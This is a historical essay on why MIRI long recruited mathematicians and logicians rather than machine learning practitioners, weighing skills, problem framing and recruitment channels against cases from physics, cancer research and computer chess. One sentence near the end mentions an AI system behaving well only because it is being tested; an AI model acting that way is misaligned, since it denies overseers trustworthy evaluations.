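In March 2016, two months before it announced its machine learning agenda, MIRI advertised for a type theorist. Type theory classifies the objects in a program or proof so that a computer can reject steps that combine them wrongly. In some programming languages, a type can be as specific as "a list of exactly five numbers" or "a proof of this theorem", and a program that the type checker accepts as having the second type is itself a proof of the theorem. MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* asks for experience of functional programming, which builds programs from functions that avoid side effects, preferably in a language with types this specific, and names Agda, Coq and Lean.

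The successful applicant would begin by implementing a strongly typed language within that same language. MIRI wanted theorem provers that could construct proofs about software containing a very similar theorem prover, a practical version of the problem of an agent that has to trust its successor. The project would probably take several years and be largely independent. It involved a lot of programming, so MIRI was no longer looking only for people who worked on paper, but none of the programming involved fitting a model to data.

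In its online question session that October, MIRI first said clearly that it wanted to recruit for machine learning. Bourgon, by then chief operating officer, said the next few hires would probably be research fellows and assistant research fellows for both agendas. Demski and Bárász would work mainly on agent foundations, so he hoped the next couple of hires after them would be "on the ML side". He gave priority to people who could write well and quickly, and said MIRI planned to grow its research team to between 13 and 17 people in the medium term.

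In February 2017, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, advertised a joint summer research internship. *CHCAI MIRI research internship in AI safety* names Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan among the centre's lead researchers, and lists inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do, among its subjects. Interns could thus work with established machine learning researchers, whom MIRI did not have. In April, MIRI's *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* sought strong programmers to support its research, especially on machine learning projects. They would start as paid interns and might then join the staff, so their trial was a period of programming work instead of a week of unsolved problems.

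The institute also advertised for a "living library", one person who would read every interesting-looking paper on AI and machine learning and keep the others informed. MIRI's *ML Living Library Opening* gives the speed and diversity of the field as the reason, and any research group might have had the same difficulty. But the advertisement also suggests that MIRI's researchers were not keeping up through their own work, whereas people who train models for a living do so to some extent without trying. A well-read specialist could tell them about a new technique but would not necessarily have used it.

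### The 2018 call for engineers

MIRI's next large change, in November 2018, took it away from machine learning again. It announced that it could now make good use of excellent engineers from a variety of backgrounds, whereas before it had known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". This account is strong evidence of whom MIRI had looked for earlier, because it comes from MIRI itself and agrees with the reading lists and workshops. It fits less well with the 2017 advertisements, which sought engineers for machine learning projects. Either those engineers had not helped much, or the 2018 account simplified what had happened.

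Applicants in 2018 had to be as capable as a very good programmer at Google, but they did not need a doctorate, research experience or an explicit background in machine learning. Much of the new work was in Haskell, a functional language that few machine learning researchers use, and MIRI's engineers often thought about their code in terms of type theory. One aim was to find a new foundation for building AI systems that was as broadly applicable as gradient descent (the usual method of training neural networks) but easier to understand and control. MIRI did not expect the resulting programs to compete with existing machine learning at practical tasks such as recognising cats in pictures. Soares had cut functional programming from the reading list four years earlier, but it had since become one of the most useful things a candidate could know.

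MIRI also changed the trial. It ran workshops of four and a half days, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, with the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that had split off from the Singularity Institute. The workshops were open only to people MIRI's recruiter thought were probably good enough to hire, so much of the selection took place beforehand. Participants spent their time trying to understand AI risk and received some training in rationality. MIRI admitted that it had been extremely strict in requiring new researchers to share its taste in problems, and it relaxed that requirement.

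In March 2019, MIRI added a note to its research guide telling software engineers and computer scientists that they could apply without already being familiar with its research. MIRI kept its older recruitment route for mathematicians. It had taken six interns and 30 summer fellows in 2018, and it still recommended the internships and fellowships to people who wanted to work on agent foundations.

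## The case that skills set the research style

One explanation for why MIRI spent years writing proofs is that its researchers knew how to write them. On this view, people work on what they can do, so a group of mathematicians and philosophers will produce theorems and arguments whatever it believes about AI, while machine learning practitioners with the same fears would have trained models. Nobody seems to have defended the view in quite so pure a form, so anyone who wants to test it has to reconstruct the argument from studies of other sciences and scattered remarks by people who have worked with machine learning.

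MIRI (2025) describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. Either theorems or experiments could serve that aim, so the aim alone did not determine MIRI's research style.

### From one logician to a whole institute

Suppose that in 2012 a logician asks whether a machine that learns will keep the goal its designers gave it. She will notice the parts of the question that resemble problems she has already solved. A machine reasoning about its own successor looks a lot like a formal system reasoning about its own proofs, and she knows the theorems about such systems. A machine learning practitioner might remember a network that scored well for weeks before anyone realised it had learned the wrong thing. The logician has no such memory, so that version of the problem doesn't occur to her, or she takes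 it for a bug that some engineer will fix.

If it does occur to her, she may try an experiment, and her network may learn nothing. Perhaps each adjustment to the parameters was ten times too large, or she has hit a real obstacle that would interest other researchers. Practitioners narrow down the cause with craft knowledge, which sociologists call tacit because it is hard to write down. She can usually tell whether a step in a proof is valid, but without that craft knowledge she can't tell a faulty program from a bad idea. As a result, after a month she has made progress in logic but has no useful results from her network.

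Learning the new trade would also cost her time. Say she produces p useful results a month with her present skills, and would produce q a month in machine learning after spending L months learning it. She has T months altogether, and she thinks a machine learning result is worth r times as much as a theorem. Changing fields pays only if

r × q × (T − L) > p × T.

Suppose p is 1/6, q is 1/10 because she would still be fairly new to the work, and the learning takes a year. In a two-year post, she should switch only if r is above 3.3, but over ten years the threshold falls to 1.9. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a researcher's beliefs could stop affecting her choice. Her opinion of which work is more important affects only r, and if her time is short enough, no plausible r will be large enough to justify switching. Candidates at MIRI's research workshops had about a week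 to make an impression, which was too short to learn a new set of skills first.

Eventually the researcher helps choose her colleagues. She can recognise a clever proof but struggles to tell a careful experiment from a lucky one, so she favours candidates like herself. A machine learning practitioner who was hired anyway would have no colleague to help with a failed training run. New researchers then start with the same gaps she had. This could happen even if nobody believed that advanced AI would be built out of logic.

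Practitioners would be just as prone to this. Someone who attended a prominent professor's machine learning group meetings for about six months noticed that almost all the professor's questions were about getting a model to do something new. The visitor several times proposed finding out why a model behaved as it did, but the professor was never very interested, since the answer wouldn't have given the model new abilities. This is one person's account of one group, and the professor's taste may explain his focus as well as his training does.

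### Particle physicists and the quark

The best-known version of this idea comes from the sociologist Andrew Pickering's *Constructing Quarks* (1984), a history of particle physics since the Second World War. Pickering calls it "opportunism in context", meaning that scientists choose the problems around them that their expertise lets them exploit. *The Hunting of the Quark* (2006), an essay on the same history, describes this opportunism within a research tradition, where theorists look for experimental results to explain and experimenters look for effects that interest the theorists.

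Hugh Pendleton, who reviewed the book for *Physics Today*, summarised it as the story of a "new physics" displacing an "old physics". The old physics studied fairly common processes at relatively low energies, while the new physics studied rare ones, usually at very high energies. The dominant theory in the new physics came to be about quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig proposed quarks separately in 1964, and Zweig treated them as real physical objects. Many theorists disliked his model, and Pickering traced part of their dislike to their tools. Nobody had seen a quark, so specialists in quantum field theory reasoned that quarks must be extremely heavy. But they combined into light particles, which meant that a very strong force had to bind them. Field theorists usually calculated the effects of a force by adding up a series such as

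a₁g + a₂g² + a₃g³ + …,

where g measures the strength of the force. For electromagnetism the corresponding number is about 1/137, so the later terms soon become negligible and a physicist can stop after a few. With a force strong enough to hold quarks together, g is not small and there is no safe place to stop. The field theorists' main technique was useless on Zweig's model, which gave them little reason to work on it.

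Phenomenologists, who apply simple models to experimental data, had plenty of practice adding up the properties of composite particles. They found the quark model very useful, although they had the same evidence as the field theorists.

Skills don't explain all the opposition. Another large group worked on S-matrix theory, which deals only with measurable quantities, namely the probabilities of what comes out of a collision given what went in. Many of them rejected quarks because they believed that no particle was fundamental.

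One episode seems to contradict Pickering directly. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, many physicists who had spent years or decades mastering quantum field theory gave it up for S-matrix theory. *The Hunting of the Quark* counts this in favour of the philosopher Steven French, who argued that physicists pursue the most promising theory rather than the one that suits their skills. The episode is a problem for a skills-first view, but a smaller one than it seems, because field theorists had developed the S-matrix approach themselves, so those who moved could take some of their mathematics with them. They also could no longer finish their calculations about the strong force using field theory.

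Larger studies suggest that skills limit how far scientists move more than whether they move. *Explore with caution* (2019), which used about 30 years of physics papers, found that most physicists almost completely change their research interests during their careers but remain in physics. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) found that learning costs shaped how 2,195 high-energy physicists moved between topics. A logician taking up deep learning would have had to move far from their existing skills.

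### Cancer researchers and "doable problems"

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Joan Fujimura studied a case in which many scientists did change their work. She interviewed and observed cancer researchers in university and company laboratories to learn why so many had started studying oncogenes, normal genes that can come to cause cancer.

She answered that oncogenes offered "doable" problems. A laboratory could investigate them with available techniques, using staff and equipment it already had or could get fairly cheaply. The results would also satisfy an audience that mattered, such as a funding agency. An important problem that failed one of these tests was a poor choice for someone who needed results soon. One virologist told her that funders would refuse a project if they were told not to expect progress within five years.

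The need for tacit skill had kept many people out of such work. Molecular biologists once needed "golden hands" with a centrifuge to separate pieces of DNA by weight, and few researchers attempted experiments that depended on this step. Then manufacturers began to sell standard equipment for electrophoresis, which uses an electric field to sort the pieces, and the experiments flourished. Manuals and ready-made materials helped other techniques spread in the same way. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a method of reading DNA, gave it to a student with no experience of sequencing. After seven months, the student had correctly worked out about 1,000 letters of the code.

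The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. Some of that rise may be relabelling, since the agency had no category for oncogenes before 1983, but hiring also changed. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York appointed the molecular biologist Paul Marks as its head, and he replaced the old leadership with other molecular biologists. "You have to work with people who've been trained to think like that," he said.

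For a logician at the Singularity Institute in 2010, a proof about a self-modifying agent was doable by Fujimura's tests, but an experiment that involved training a deep network was not. Training a network took specialised technique and equipment, which the logician would have lacked, along with any colleague who could help. The proof needed a whiteboard, and the institute's own researchers and supporters were keen to read it.

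Her case also shows how a skills-first explanation can go wrong. Established laboratories changed direction once the new techniques became easier to learn, so their old skills had held them in place only until then. She also didn't think the techniques were enough by themselves. Researchers used oncogene theory to decide what to look for with them, and the theory's supporters published lists of questions that other laboratories could start on at once. The publisher's summary of her later book, *Crafting Science*, describes theories, technologies and practices as things that scientists construct together. If so, it may be impossible to say whether skills or ideas came first.

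AI risk had no such list of experiments in 2010. Even an excellent practitioner who shared all of MIRI's fears would have had trouble naming a small network whose behaviour would reveal much about a machine far more intelligent than people. After five years of practice in training models, MIRI's logicians would have had the technique but still not known what to test. This seems a more serious problem for the view that skills alone set the research style than the example of the physicists who left field theory.

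Karin Knorr-Cetina, in *New developments in science studies*, reports that sociologists who watched scientists at work broadly agreed that the logic of research is "indexical and opportunistic", meaning that it depends on the circumstances and materials at hand. But Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, doubted that science can be explained by causes that stay fixed while the work goes on. Instruments don't work as expected, scientists adjust, and their aims and methods change along the way. A logician who struggled with a neural network for a year would end up with different skills, and probably with different ideas about which problems mattered.

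### What practitioners have said about MIRI

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* expressed doubt that people at MIRI had systematically gained a hands-on understanding of AI systems, even small ones. The reviewer's only direct contact with the community had been some recent online training sessions run by the Center for Applied Rationality. But one person who replied, and who had worked on and off in or near machine learning since the 1990s, made a similar criticism in more detail.

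To this practitioner, MIRI in the 2010s had seemed to be making the classic mistake of assuming that people would be able to understand most of an intelligent machine's inner workings. Its papers reminded the practitioner of Cyc, a long-running attempt to build AI from handwritten logical rules. The practitioner suspected that much of MIRI's "gut knowledge" of real AI dated only from OpenAI's early GPT language models. A cheap experiment, in the practitioner's view, would correct the mistake. Anyone who fitted a camera, a small computer and a simple gripper to a robot vacuum cleaner would learn within a year that the robot receives only an array of numbers and can at best assign probabilities to "apple", "Coke can" or "some unknown reddish object", a lesson speech researchers had learned decades earlier.

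The practitioner based this criticism on limited reading, mostly of abstracts. The practitioner also credited MIRI with proving that some approaches could never work, and accepted another reader's correction that Yudkowsky had attacked Cyc for years and favoured methods based on probability. The practitioner added that many brilliant scientists had made the same mistake for a decade or more, particularly in language processing and simplified planning problems. Those scientists could program well. If the diagnosis is right, general technical ability did not prevent the mistake, and MIRI specifically lacked experience with messy data.

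According to the practitioner, a lack of experience left MIRI with a wrong belief about intelligence, and that belief led to the proofs. This account also differs slightly from the pure skills view, because it adds an arrow from skill mix to framing in the causal diagram. If so, hands-on work would have changed MIRI's research style mainly by changing its researchers' beliefs, and an experiment that gave them the skills but kept their beliefs as they were in 2010 would miss most of the effect.

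In a separate discussion of how to train AI safety researchers, one participant argued that learning from one's own engineering mistakes is inefficient, and that reading about other people's failures would teach more than years of practice. That may well be true of general lessons about how complex systems break. It's less convincing for a logician whose network has learned nothing, because she has to find out which of the many known faults her network has.

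### A programmer's institute that turned to logic

Yudkowsky himself is the hardest case for the skills view. He was a self-taught programmer and writer, so an institute whose style followed his skills should have produced software and essays. For its first decade, it tried to do roughly that. Early plans included Flare, a new programming language for building AI, and *Yudkowsky and MIRI* quotes the promise that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. The essays on rationality followed, but by 2013 the institute's main research was in mathematical logic.

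A defender of the skills view could answer that Yudkowsky wrote only some of the mathematics. MIRI credited the three most successful approaches at its April 2013 workshop to Christiano, LaVictoire and Fallenstein, so the style of the work did match the training of many of the people who did it. The kind of programming Yudkowsky did had also never involved much fitting of models to data. When his plans to write an AI came to nothing, he could still reason about one.

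The timing is evidence against the idea that skills set the research style. The Singularity Institute had already assigned Friendly AI to theoretical computer scientists in a 2010 paper, and in 2012 Muehlhauser was asking for people with the ability of olympiad medallists, before the institute had a full-time team with its own habits. Soares also doesn't fit the explanation, because he gave up software engineering, which he could already do, for the logic the institute wanted. Skills therefore explain poorly why MIRI took up proofs, though they better explain why it kept writing them once it had staff who were good at it.

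Yudkowsky's views on how advanced AI would be built may not explain MIRI's choice of logic either. Duncan Sabien, writing as a MIRI employee, understood him to have been fairly agnostic all along about the methods and architecture that would produce such AI. If so, the researchers' skills become a more plausible explanation, but an agnostic also has a good reason to prefer theorems about idealised agents, since such theorems don't depend on any particular architecture.

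### What should have happened if skills came first

If researchers' skills determined their research style, those with machine learning training should have changed the work soon after they arrived, even if they agreed with MIRI about the nature of the problem. A practitioner who joined and was content to write proofs for years would be evidence against this explanation. Researchers without the training should have found it hard to switch styles, and should often have kept writing proofs even after they began to expect advanced AI to come from deep learning.

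The time it takes to learn machine learning matters a great deal. If the logician with a two-year post needs three months to learn it instead of twelve, the value of r at which she should switch falls from 3.3 to 1.9. Keeping the learning time at twelve months but extending her post to ten years has the same effect. If a mathematician could become useful in machine learning within a few months, a lack of skills could explain a delay of a year or so, but could hardly explain a decade of work on logic.

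The timing of any change is also informative. Cancer researchers moved to new work when standard tools made it easy. If AI risk researchers were like them, they should have moved when good free software for neural networks appeared, and not simply when they changed their minds about deep learning. These explanations are hard to separate because the software and a reason to change their minds came close together. Google released TensorFlow, its library for building neural networks, in November 2015, and four months later DeepMind's AlphaGo, which relied on deep networks, beat one of the world's best Go players.

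## The case that the view of the problem selected the skills

Two readers of Soares's research guide disagreed about why MIRI had so many mathematicians. One pointed out that a company full of C# programmers will recommend working in C#, and suspected that MIRI's mathematicians had recommended mathematics for the same reason. The other replied that this had the causation backwards, and that MIRI had advertised for mathematicians because its problem needed mathematics. The order of events partly tests the second account, since MIRI's view of the problem can only have selected its staff if the view came first.

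### From code to mathematics

In September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished design for a machine that would improve itself. When someone asked the following June whether he had started building it, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he first needed "a programming community capable of coding it".

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. Yudkowsky wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology might otherwise destroy humanity first. Volunteers would develop the core as open-source software, as they had with Linux, and companies would use early versions to make ordinary programming cheaper. The Singularity Institute would begin with one or two full-time developers. Once the institute existed, in July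 2000, Yudkowsky replaced the open-source project with a private research team, but the team's job was still to design a program.

This plan had no obvious place for machine learning practitioners either. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, which is roughly how deep learning later succeeded. The institute therefore had reason to look for programmers at first and mathematicians later, but it never had much reason to hire people who fitted models to data.

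Yudkowsky continued to work on designs for a while. Yudkowsky (2000) announced a second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* and declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. It drew on evolutionary psychology and was closer to cognitive science than to mathematics.

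In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realising that it would have been catastrophic, so far as the proposal was coherent. He decided that he had to say "I'm not ready to write code", although saying so lowered a person's status among people trying to build general AI. He also concluded that he should not proceed until he positively knew it was safe. That standard favours mathematics, because an unsafe AI might pass every test until nobody could stop it, whereas a proof could in principle rule the danger out. But Yudkowsky was writing six years later, and he explains why he stopped planning to code, not why he turned to theorems.

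The new direction is clear in what the institute asked people to do. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, from before the institute changed its name, lists decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI" first among its sample projects. In 2011 Yudkowsky told an interviewer that he meant to study mathematics for at least a year and then work on the decision theory of self-modifying systems. He still hoped to implement the theory and run the AI, but he had moved the programming to the end of the plan.

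The clearest statement linking the problem to the hiring dates from June 2012. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* explains that the institute was trying to recruit people with talent in mathematics and computer science because Friendly AI required researchers to invent new mathematics. In January 2013 Helm wrote in the introduction to his reading list that he had once assumed Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem but had found it was "mostly a math problem". The institute gave this reason well before most of the hiring, so it was probably not just justifying choices it had already made. Fallenstein and Soares did not join until 2014.

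### The mathematicians who were already there

The institute had mathematically skilled people before it began to recruit them systematically. According to Open Philanthropy (2011), Peter de Blanc was already a research fellow in February 2011, when the institute still planned to build a Friendly AI team "down the line". That year he published a mathematical paper on a small part of the self-modification problem. Herreshoff, who didn't join the staff until 2017, was already working with Yudkowsky in the summers while studying at Stanford. Yudkowsky said he had watched Herreshoff take 30 seconds to prove a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour.

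Colleagues like these could have influenced how Yudkowsky saw the problem. Someone who works beside a very fast mathematician may start to look for questions that such a person could answer. This is hard to rule out, because the influence would have been informal and would not appear in the institute's published reasons.

However, Yudkowsky wanted to study mathematics even though he considered himself weak at it. When the interviewer asked why, he answered, "A sense of inadequacy", and said that by a real mathematician's standard he knew practically no advanced mathematics. He did think he had one relevant talent, recognising whether a result looked right. He expected about 95% of the difficulty to lie in working out which theorem was true and worth proving, and the rest in proving it.

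De Blanc and Herreshoff probably made the mathematical direction more practical, and may have strengthened Yudkowsky's belief in it. But the institute's 2010 paper had already described the work as a job for theoretical computer scientists, so this view of the problem came before the team, although at least one mathematician was already involved by then.

### Philosophy, mathematics, engineering

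In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Muehlhauser explained the reasoning behind the hiring, using causation as his example. Philosophers argued for centuries about whether people could learn what causes what without experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others used probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how quantities depend on one another, to show that this is sometimes possible. Engineers then wrote software that can infer causes from a data set in seconds.

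A small case shows what the mathematics added. Suppose someone records each morning whether it rained (R), whether the sprinkler ran (S) and whether the grass is wet (W). Rain and the sprinkler have nothing to do with each other, so

P(R, S) = P(R) × P(S).

But on a morning when the grass is wet, finding that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. Among the wet mornings, therefore,

P(R, S | W) ≠ P(R | W) × P(S | W).

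If the influence ran in a chain, from rain to wet grass to the sprinkler, rain and the sprinkler would instead be related overall but unrelated once it was known whether the grass was wet. A program that checks which quantities are related can therefore infer that rain and the sprinkler both cause wet grass, provided that no unrecorded factor is involved and the pattern is not a coincidence. Philosophers had long discussed causation, but a computer could use the idea only after someone had turned it into conditions like these.

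Muehlhauser thought each part of Friendly AI lay somewhere on the same route. Pearl's work had reached engineering. Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the observations and favours the shorter ones, was mathematics with only very limited working versions. "Superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that reasoners who know they think alike should cooperate, had mostly become mathematics through work by LaVictoire and others on programs that read each other's code. Researchers had formalised only toy versions of two pieces of the self-modification problem, to understand it better and not because they thought they had solved it.

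On this view, a programmer has little to do until a problem nears the third stage. Muehlhauser had drawn that conclusion in the discussion of Helm's reading list. He wrote that most of the open problems were still philosophy and that the institute's task was to turn them into mathematics and then solve them, so it was "not (at this stage) looking to hire great programmers".

One reader objected to the institute's talk of "new fundamental math", arguing that existing math could express most problems and that nobody understood this one well enough to know what math it would need. Another replied that only a mathematical theory could give an accurate enough understanding of the subject, so it made sense to have mathematicians work on it even if the outcome was uncertain.

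That doesn't explain why an institute whose problems were mostly philosophical didn't hire more philosophers. In the discussion of *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, one reader asked why the plan seemed to pair one philosophically minded person with a team of mathematicians, who might not be able to catch that person's mistakes. Another reader thought researchers should work closely with psychologists and neuroscientists, because a Friendly AI would need to know what human values are and how the brain implements them. Helm said he would have recommended many more courses in philosophy and psychology if most of them weren't "so horribly wrong".

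The institute's view of the problem only partly determined which skills it looked for. That view was a reason to postpone hiring programmers, but the preference for mathematicians over philosophers and psychologists also depended on a low opinion of how universities taught philosophy and psychology.

Muehlhauser himself saw a risk in the step from philosophy to mathematics. He thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". For example, some sophisticated thinkers had wrongly believed that Solomonoff induction completely solved the problem of learning from experience. A mathematician can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions but may still not notice what the definitions omit. MIRI was also recruiting before it had finished describing the problems. According to Open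 Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky still had many of them to write up in October 2013.

### Shannon's chess program

The spare-time AI programmer who wanted a standard textbook on Soares's reading list had a larger complaint, that MIRI's research was irrelevant to his work. He cared enough about safety to follow that research, and he called himself MIRI's "nightmare scenario" because he was trying to build a general AI outside any institution.

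Soares answered with an analogy from chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly, in principle. Score every finished game 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and then work backwards. The value V of an earlier position P is

- the highest V among the positions the machine can move to, if it is the machine's turn;
- the lowest V among the positions the opponent can move to, if it is the opponent's turn.

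A computer that could work through every possible game this way would never make a mistake, but there are far too many games for any computer to do this. Soares argued that Shannon needed ingenuity and a good knowledge of computer science to find this procedure, but didn't need to know the tricks of the game-playing programs of his day. Those tricks became essential later, in the half-century of work that led to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

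Soares thought friendly AI had not yet reached the stage of Shannon's paper, because nobody could define "friendly" precisely enough to program it, even on a computer with unlimited power. He expected knowledge of modern AI to become crucial only later.

The programmer replied with a principle from the textbook he had recommended, which is that a program can find a route faster by searching from both ends and meeting in the middle. For a six-step route with ten choices at each step, a program searching from one end may have to examine 1,000,000 possibilities, while one searching from both ends examines about 2,000. He wanted MIRI likewise to work forwards from theory and backwards from designs that people could build. Otherwise, it might arrive at a theory that no buildable machine could satisfy. Soares said that MIRI wasn't searching for designs yet, because it was still looking for the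 target.

Kaj Sotala, another reader, had some sympathy for both of them, but pointed out that Shannon had at least known that chess was a game in which two players take turns moving different kinds of pieces. If Shannon had looked for a way to win any game at all, including football and tag, he would probably have found nothing useful. Similarly, MIRI might spend years defining friendliness for agents that maximise expected utility, while practical AI researchers discovered that this was the wrong way to think about decisions. MIRI's results would then be useless even with unlimited computing power.

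Soares agreed that researchers had to understand computation and logic, but thought that modern AI resembled the programming techniques of the 1950s more than the rules of chess. Sotala's example was not far-fetched, however, since Soares said elsewhere in the same discussion that there was about a 15% chance that the standard theory of expected utility would prove inadequate.

They also expected different timelines. The programmer thought unsafe AI could be 5 to 20 years away and wanted MIRI to study ways of confining an AI. Soares's 95% range was 5 to 150 years, with a mean of around 50, and he agreed that safety researchers should aim to be ready in 20 to 30 years. That goal looks hard to meet by his own analogy, because 47 years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue.

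The history of computer chess partly supports each side. History of Information's *Shannon Issues the First Technical Paper on Computer Chess* describes the paper as entirely theoretical, with no mention of programming an actual machine. But in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) was interested in a program for "a modern general purpose computer", and he went beyond perfect play to give a practical formula for scoring an unfinished position. He compared two ways of using the formula. A "Type A" program examines every line of play to a certain depth, while a "Type B" program follows only those that look important. Shannon worked on the ideal and the approximation together, and this is closer to what the programmer was asking for than Soares's account suggests.

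Shannon's general idea lasted better than his practical judgement, which is a point in Soares's favour. Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* notes that he and other early programmers preferred Type B, but that Type A became stronger in the 1970s because of faster computers and better algorithms. But the ideal of perfect play did not help with a problem Shannon had already noticed. He wrote in Scientific American in February 1950 that the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. Because a perfect player makes no mistakes, a definition of perfect play does not explain how to learn from them.

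The analogy with chess is weakest where MIRI most needed it. Shannon only had to find a procedure, because everyone already agreed on the rules of chess and on what counts as winning. MIRI had to work out what counted as success, and a mistake there could make a correct proof worthless. One reader described a friend in graduate school who wrote axioms for an idealised version of some problems in field theory and showed that the system had many useful properties. The friend's adviser then proved that only the trivial theory satisfied the axioms.

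### A bet against neural networks?

In 2015 Soares wrote a fuller defence for MIRI. He proposed looking for problems that nobody could solve even if the task were much easier than it really is. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to maximize a score reported by some indestructible box, the programmer could use brute force. The computer would try every program up to some length as a model of the box and choose the actions that those models predicted would score best. But no such score exists for the amount of diamond in the world. The machine would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and still find them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power.

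Soares thought that solutions to such problems would be useful whatever kind of AI people built, much as probability theory is useful in many designs. This is the main defence against the charge that MIRI backed the wrong technology. One critic later argued that Yudkowsky had in effect bet against neural networks by hiring people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy and by ignoring neuroscience and early deep learning. A defender replied that MIRI's researchers had been asking what people would want from an AI and what might prevent them from getting it, not how to build one, and that those questions apply to neural networks as much as to any other kind of AI.

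Yudkowsky has also denied that MIRI used logic because it expected AI systems to be logical. MIRI assumed away all but one of the big obstacles so that researchers could confront that one directly. It chose to study how a self-modifying AI could trust its successors partly because it could state this problem clearly enough for several people to work on it. The critic largely accepted that MIRI had wanted its research to apply to any AI, but still thought MIRI had missed an opportunity to study neural networks.

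The defence explains why mathematicians could do useful work without knowing how AI would be built. It explains less well why MIRI hired so few people who weren't mathematicians. An institute that was undecided between technologies might have hired one or two people who understood each, although with three researchers in 2014 it could not have covered many. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan also shows that he was not undecided in the early years.

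MIRI's criteria for choosing problems had a similar effect. MIRI kept only problems that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, that people could not safely leave to a machine, and on which it could do productive mathematical research immediately. A question that needed experiments on trained networks would fail the last criterion, however important it was. The available researchers also partly determined what counted as productive. So the view of the problem came first, but the skills it attracted could then help reinforce it.

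One reader of the 2015 essay argued that modern AI was more like computer graphics, where there are no exact answers and people compare approximations by experiment. Another thought that imagining unlimited computing power could lead researchers to the wrong question. A machine with unlimited computing power might keep a single, complete model of the world, and would then have a serious problem if "carbon atom" disappeared from it. A real machine would switch between several rough models, and the difficulty would be keeping "carbon atom" matched up across them. That reader thought experimental machine learning was the best way to study this. If that was right, dropping the assumption of unlimited computing power would have changed whom MIRI needed to hire.

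Soares replied that people in the 1970s could have said the same about expert systems, the collections of handwritten rules that were then a leading approach to AI, before Pearl's models replaced many improvised rules with a general theory. In the same comment, he imagined asking a programmer from the future how a general AI built its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the method, but wondered whether his critic expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

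The first reader answered that Pearl's models had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were finally replacing them almost everywhere. The answer about a big neural net has since proved much closer to the truth than the one Soares expected. Developers have built very capable systems without the theory that Soares thought was missing. Their success doesn't refute his separate claim about safety, because people may be able to build a powerful system without understanding it and still be unable to make it safe.

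In 2022, some machine learning researchers who work on safety made the broader criticism that a problem isn't mathematical just because people want it to be. Their main example was computer vision, which many very able researchers in the 1980s treated as applied mathematics, using geometry, probability and optimisation. They had largely completed the geometric analysis by the 1990s, but computers became good at recognising objects mainly through large amounts of data, more computing power and deep learning.

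These critics also wanted to begin by defining the problem, but for them a good definition was usually a metric, meaning a scored test that lets many researchers compare their methods and notice small improvements. MIRI wanted a definition that would hold for an ideal agent. Both approaches make a vague goal precise, but only the metric requires someone who can train a model.

The history of computer vision is better evidence about how to make AI capable than about how to make it safe, because a vision program that mistakes a cat for a dog does little harm and its builders can correct it. A high test score is also less reassuring if a system may be behaving well only because it is being tested.

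The same critics also gave a reason to doubt that practitioners would have achieved much for MIRI in its early years. New machine learning methods regularly replace old ones, and the critics found it very hard to imagine that anyone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could have developed a technique that would still be useful in 2022. Data sets and people could have had a more lasting effect. If more researchers had been working on safety in 2009, some would have become professors by 2022 and would have been training their own students.

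## The case that the recruitment channels decided the mix

On this explanation, the early AI risk community had few machine learning practitioners because few of them read the blogs and mailing lists where it recruited. The community's view of the problem and the skills of its existing staff would have had little effect. For example, if 3% of a website's readers work in AI, an institute that fills ten posts only from those readers, without regard to profession, would hire 0.3 AI specialists on average.

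The explanation is easier to test than the other two because LessWrong surveyed its readers about their work. If a share p of the readers belongs to some profession, and an institute picks n readers at random, the expected number from that profession is n × p. The chance of getting at least k of them is

Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. A result with a very small chance suggests that the institute was not picking at random, or that the people who applied were unlike the other readers.

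### From mailing lists to summer programmes

The earliest channels were mailing lists for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits through technology. The discussion started on the Extropians list and continued on SL4 from 2000. *Overcoming Bias* and LessWrong came later, and each new channel drew part of its audience from an older one. According to LessWrong, some of its users came from SL4, and 22% of respondents to its 2012 survey had been reading since *Overcoming Bias*.

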